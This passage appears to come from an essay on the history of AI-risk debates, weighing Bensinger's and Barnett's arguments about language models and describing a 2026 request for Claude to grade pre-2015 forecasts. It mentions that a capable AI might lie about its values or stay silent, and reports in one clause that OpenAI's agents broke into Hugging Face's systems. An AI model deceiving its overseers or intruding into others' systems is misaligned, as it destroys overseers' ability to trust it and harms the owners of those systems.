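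Bensinger has the stronger case on the narrow question, because an argument about what a superintelligence would do with its goals doesn't need a premise about when machines learn English. The timing matters more for what people can do before superintelligence arrives. If language had come just before general intelligence, nobody would have had years to question a fairly harmless machine about its judgments, or to have one model check another's work in plain words. But Barnett's proposal depends on the model answering honestly. He acknowledged that an AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, and good answers from GPT-4 don't show what a more capable system would do.

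In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, a participant in the early debates asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to judge how well several documents from before 2015 had predicted events. He used the same words to sum up its verdict on Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and on Bostrom's book, saying that each got the shape of the problem mostly right and the shape of the technology "mostly wrong". He had Claude look for errors in its own findings but had not vetted them himself. The assessments point to passages worth rereading, and the verdict on the technology agrees with Bensinger's admission about language, but they add no independent evidence.
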